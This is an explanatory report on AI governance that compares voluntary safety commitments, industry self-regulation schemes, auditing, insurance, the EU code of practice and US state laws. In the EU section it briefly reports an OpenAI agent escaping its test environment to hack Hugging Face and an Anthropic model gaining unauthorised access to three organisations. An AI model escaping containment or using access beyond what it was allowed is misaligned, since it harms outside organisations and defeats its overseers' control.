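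Senators from both parties were discussing a milder approach, a "duty of care" under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Good test results might have satisfied such a request, but the government would not necessarily have run the tests.

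These talks had stalled by 29 September. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November elections. Two days later, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat.

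The companies signed the White House accord on the same day that news of the stalled talks appeared. The accord may have made a law seem less urgent, but it probably did not cause the talks to fail, because they were already in trouble. The companies avoided a new federal duty that autumn and instead made promises that carried no penalties.

Compulsory testing was back on the agenda by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If Congress wrote the criteria and procedure into law,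 developers would at least know before a launch what the government expected of them.

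## How well voluntary promises are kept, and what can back them

Companies have had much longer to keep their 2023 promises to the White House than those in the September 2026 accord, and researchers have checked what they did.

### The 2023 promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies: the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws in its AI. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every company separately, agreed on 76% of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

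The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
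| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because Wang and colleagues score Palantir's protection of model weights at 0% in their text and 100% in a table. Protecting weights is the weakest area on either figure. The 92% in the top row is inflated because half of the companies make no audio or image models and got those points automatically. The other half averaged 84%.

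A company can keep its promises and still score low, because the score counts only kept promises that have public evidence. If companies kept 90% of their promises but published evidence for only 60% of those they kept, they would score 54%, the same as if they kept 60% and published evidence for 90% of those. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to tell the public anything, and describing security in detail may help thieves.

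Secrecy may explain some low scores better than others. A reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, so the 34% in that row probably reflects what companies did. At least one company met each of the three indicators on protecting weights, which suggests that the others could have disclosed something too.

Some scores may be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, so Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents child abuse from being detected. The scores are also not evidence that the promises changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the commitments were closer to what the first group was already doing.

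They recommend that future promises define success, suit each company's business, and require public proof, such as a report after six months. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others have agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles. This newest pledge may be hard to score because it includes commitments that support "a human-centred approach" to AI, and researchers would first have to decide what that means.

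### What companies' safety frameworks promise

A company can easily keep a promise that requires little of it, so Stelling, Murray and colleagues examined the promises themselves in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). In December 2025 they rated the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

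They also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice of any competitor on every criterion:

| Area | Median company | Best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

AI companies have had far less time than airlines to develop their methods, so nobody should expect scores near 100%. But the shorter time does not explain the gap between 18% and 54%, because at least one competitor had already adopted each missing practice.

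The frameworks were often vague on the most important points. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and few said who would decide. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet identified. Several judged their own risks relative to competitors' models, so one careless release could lower the standard for everyone. Some companies had weakened their promises in later versions without explaining why.

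These ratings assess companies' written frameworks, not their conduct. A company that promised a lot and did nothing would score well, and a short framework would score badly even if the company had excellent safeguards. Most of the researchers work for SaferAI, which helped develop the rating criteria, and others might weight those criteria differently.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

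Older industries provide better evidence on whether joining a voluntary scheme changes what companies do. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Four years later the main American chemical trade association launched the Responsible Care programme and required its members to follow codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. In the programme's early years, nobody outside the industry checked whether members followed the codes, and the association did not expel companies for breaking them.

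King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' plants with other chemical plants between 1987 and 1996, using the toxic releases that American law already required plants to report to a public register. They weighted each plant's releases by toxicity, then compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in that line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to join. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggested they improved more slowly.

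Adverse selection is the tendency of a scheme to attract the members it least wants, because they gain most from its good name. Suppose membership costs 1 in fees, and the scheme's good name is worth 5 to a disreputable company and 2 to a reputable one. If nobody checks conduct, the disreputable company gains 4 by joining and the reputable one gains 1. Now suppose the scheme expels members that break its rules, and following them costs the disreputable company 6 and the reputable one 0.5. The disreputable company would lose 2 by joining, so it stays out, while the reputable one still gains 0.5.

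Without checks, a voluntary program may get worse over time. As the public learns that members are no cleaner than other companies, membership does less for a company's reputation, and clean companies leave once it is worth less to them than the fee.

Lenox and Nash (2003) compared Responsible Care with three other trade associations' programmes and concluded that a credible threat of expulsion helps to keep out heavy polluters. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) found that plants owned by Responsible Care members polluted about 16% more than similar plants owned by non-members, but their companion paper found that membership substantially reduced accidents. An accident is visible and expensive for the company, while most of the harm from ordinary pollution falls on the neighbours. Responsible Care's trade association later required members to have outsiders certify their management systems.

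The comparison with AI fails in two ways. First, many Responsible Care members were unknown to the public and could hide behind the industry's name, while most leading AI developers are famous. Second, in Wang and colleagues' study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%, which looks like the opposite of adverse selection. But those scores measure published evidence, and the Forum's members are large companies with staff to write it.

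AI also has no equivalent of the register of toxic releases. To repeat King and Lenox's study, researchers would need comparable records of harm from companies inside and outside a scheme, before and after the members joined. Voluntary disclosure cannot supply these, because the companies that refuse to join are also likely to refuse to disclose.

### The nuclear industry's private inspectors

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private scheme that had real force. Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. Rees (1994) tells its early history in *Hostages of Each Other*.

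INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies, who watch operators at work and can recognise bad habits that a written report would miss. INPO then grades the plant. It doesn't publish the grade, but in the period Rees studied, it told the heads of all the companies at a private annual meeting who had done well and who badly.

The industry's own insurer required companies to belong to INPO and charged lower premiums for plants with better grades. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also shut a plant that private pressure had failed to improve. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant for years with little effect. After the closure, it sent the company's board a damning assessment, and the company's leaders soon left.

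The operators also feared one another's mistakes, because another serious accident could have turned the public against every reactor in the country. By law, all reactor owners contribute to compensation if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers. A well-run company therefore had a strong reason to help a badly run one, or to report it to INPO.

Emergency shutdowns of American reactors became much rarer over the next two decades. INPO probably helped, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much INPO helped.

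AI developers share some of this common fate. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the European Commission questioned more than 30 AI companies in August 2026, after incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. But OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and either might gain from a scandal at the other, while most nuclear companies sold power in separate regions and could teach each other without losing customers. Reactors also change slowly, so an inspector's experience stays useful for decades, whereas a leading AI model may be out of date within months. Above all, no American regulator licenses AI models, so if a company ignores a private inspector's advice, the inspector has nobody to turn to.

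### Ways to back a promise

Governments, customers and insurers can supply some of the force that AI schemes lack. The main options are:

| Backing | Who can impose it | What it fixes | How a company can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid outside auditors | Governments, investors, large customers | Outsiders no longer have to take the company's word | Hire a lenient auditor or ask a narrow question |
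| Purchasing rules | Governments and large customers | Careful companies win more business | Give up the contract, or comply only for the product that the buyer uses |
| Insurance and liability | Legislatures, courts, insurers | Careless companies pay more | Hold too little money to pay for a disaster |
| Legal credit for joining | Regulators that enforce a binding law | Members get something that others don't | Sign, then do the minimum |
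| Mandatory disclosure | Legislatures | Companies cannot simply stay silent | Write vaguely, or define the key terms to suit themselves |

Auditors can look at secrets that a company could never publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out serious deception only at the highest level, and nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. A company that says an auditor has approved its model should therefore name the level. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, such as after a major update to the model.

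Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a remedy for lenient auditing in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other technicians repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

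Under the White House accord, each AI company hires its own auditor. Companies could instead pay into a fund like the one in Gujarat and let an independent body choose their auditors. This would be harder for AI, because few organisations can audit a leading model, and checking someone's judgement about a model's risks is harder than repeating a measurement of smoke. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees American financial auditors, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

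Purchasing rules need no new regulator, since a health service or defence ministry can refuse to buy an unaudited model. They have little effect on a company that sells mainly to consumers. A powerful buyer may also use them for purposes other than safety. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute about how the military could use the company's models, not after a failed safety test.

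Insurance works only if insurers can tell careful developers from careless ones. Suppose a careful developer can expect accidents to cost it 2 units a year, and a careless one 10. An insurer that cannot tell them apart must charge both about 6. If the careful developer is willing to pay only 4, it will go without insurance, and the price for the careless one will rise to 10. Shared tests could let the insurer offer the careful developer a price near 2, which would reward it for taking part in them.

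The threat of a lawsuit gives a company too little reason to guard against the worst dangers, because the damage could exceed what the company can pay. A company worth 100 that causes damage of 1,000 can pay only a tenth of the cost. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount insurers are willing to cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether ordinary business policies may exclude damage caused by AI, and to require their AI suppliers to have explicit cover for it.

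### The European Union's code of practice

The European Union has paired a voluntary code with a binding law. Independent experts wrote the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025 (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models. A third chapter, on safety and security, is for developers whose models pose a systemic risk.

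A company that refuses to sign the EU code of practice must still obey the AI Act, but it has to prove its compliance another way. For companies that sign, the European Commission promises to focus on whether they follow the code, which should mean less paperwork and fewer surprises. Signatories can also expect smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

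The law makes signing cheaper than refusing. Suppose following the code costs a company 6 units, while proving compliance in its own way costs 10. Signing then saves the company 4 units, whereas without the law it could refuse and pay nothing. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, which is an exaggeration, since Meta refused.

About 26 companies were among the first to sign, according to Kroet (2025). By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta, which had argued that the code restricts innovation, still had not signed, and neither had leading Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

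The code fills some of the gaps that Stelling and colleagues found. Eight of the 12 companies they rated did not mention an executive in charge of risk or any similar role. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who checks that the system works. They must also give those people enough money, staff and computing power.

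Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and order a company to reduce a risk. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million.

These powers had some influence before they took effect. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model, while Anthropic faced pressure to do the same with Claude Mythos. According to IAPP, a Commission spokesperson said that once the powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

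The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions. The office has since pressed OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer: an OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations. It judged the documents the two companies had voluntarily disclosed insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Both companies had signed the code, but they still faced questions and had not volunteered enough information to satisfy the office.

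By late November the Commission was still gathering information on how many incidents had happened, how they had affected Europe and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The law also has gaps. Its duties for models with systemic risk begin when a developer puts a model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that, by OpenAI's account, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal one it never released. Unintended model behavior that causes no measurable harm may not trigger a report either. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2027 to comply, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

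The AI Office may also struggle to check what companies tell it. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), little more than one for each company that received questions in August. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, researchers and campaigners complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations and want the EU to verify claims about computing power and test results.

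*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that access alone would not be enough, because companies still partly decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. It proposes requiring companies to disclose these choices in a standard public form, without telling them what to choose. Outsiders could then at least see when two companies that both call their models safe mean different things.

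### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 makes several voluntary practices mandatory. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it significantly, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. This rule directly addresses the unexplained weakening that Stelling and colleagues found.

Developers must also publish a report when they release a new model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far they used outside evaluators, though the law does not require them to use any. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which the European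 rules may miss. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. It requires companies to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026, or about $1 million every 13 minutes. The fine alone will not deter a leading developer, but a public finding that the company broke its own safety rules might.

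Both laws also let companies write most of the rules they must follow. A company that promises to pause development at a certain test score risks a fine if it continues, while one that says it "may consider" a pause does not. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as violating a framework. Companies may write vaguer frameworks to avoid fines unless regulators specify what the frameworks must contain at a minimum.

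### Should testing stay voluntary?

Companies can make voluntary promises quickly, but they may take longer to act on them. Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, three years before the EU could enforce its rules for general-purpose models. By the end of 2024, no company had shown that it met all 30 indicators Wang and colleagues used to measure compliance with the commitments.

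Voluntary schemes are also flexible. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies can try different methods, use the same approach in several countries and focus on more than avoiding legal trouble. Flexibility is useful because a threshold can go out of date in a year or two, but it also lets a company weaken a promise when it becomes inconvenient. Legislators can keep some of that flexibility by writing the duty into law and letting a technical body update the details, as the EU has tried to do with its code.

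The argument from candour is stronger. People are more willing to admit mistakes to someone who cannot punish them, and INPO might have learned much less if it had published every grade. But the law can protect candour too. American pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report promptly. A similar rule for AI could protect a developer that quickly reports a dangerous flaw but not one that hides it.

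Perhaps the best reason for legislators to be cautious is that tests of AI are immature. If a law in early 2026 had required models to fail AISI's hardest hacking test, it would have relied on a network that a model completed in April. A bad compulsory test could also officially certify a dangerous model as safe. But a law can require companies to say which tests they ran, what they found and who checked the results without setting a pass mark, while evaluators keep improving the tests.

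Opponents of compulsory testing also fear that officials will use their power unfairly. The Fable 5 dispute gives that fear some support, although it happened under a voluntary regime. A law that sets out when officials can block a model would limit the government as well as AI companies.
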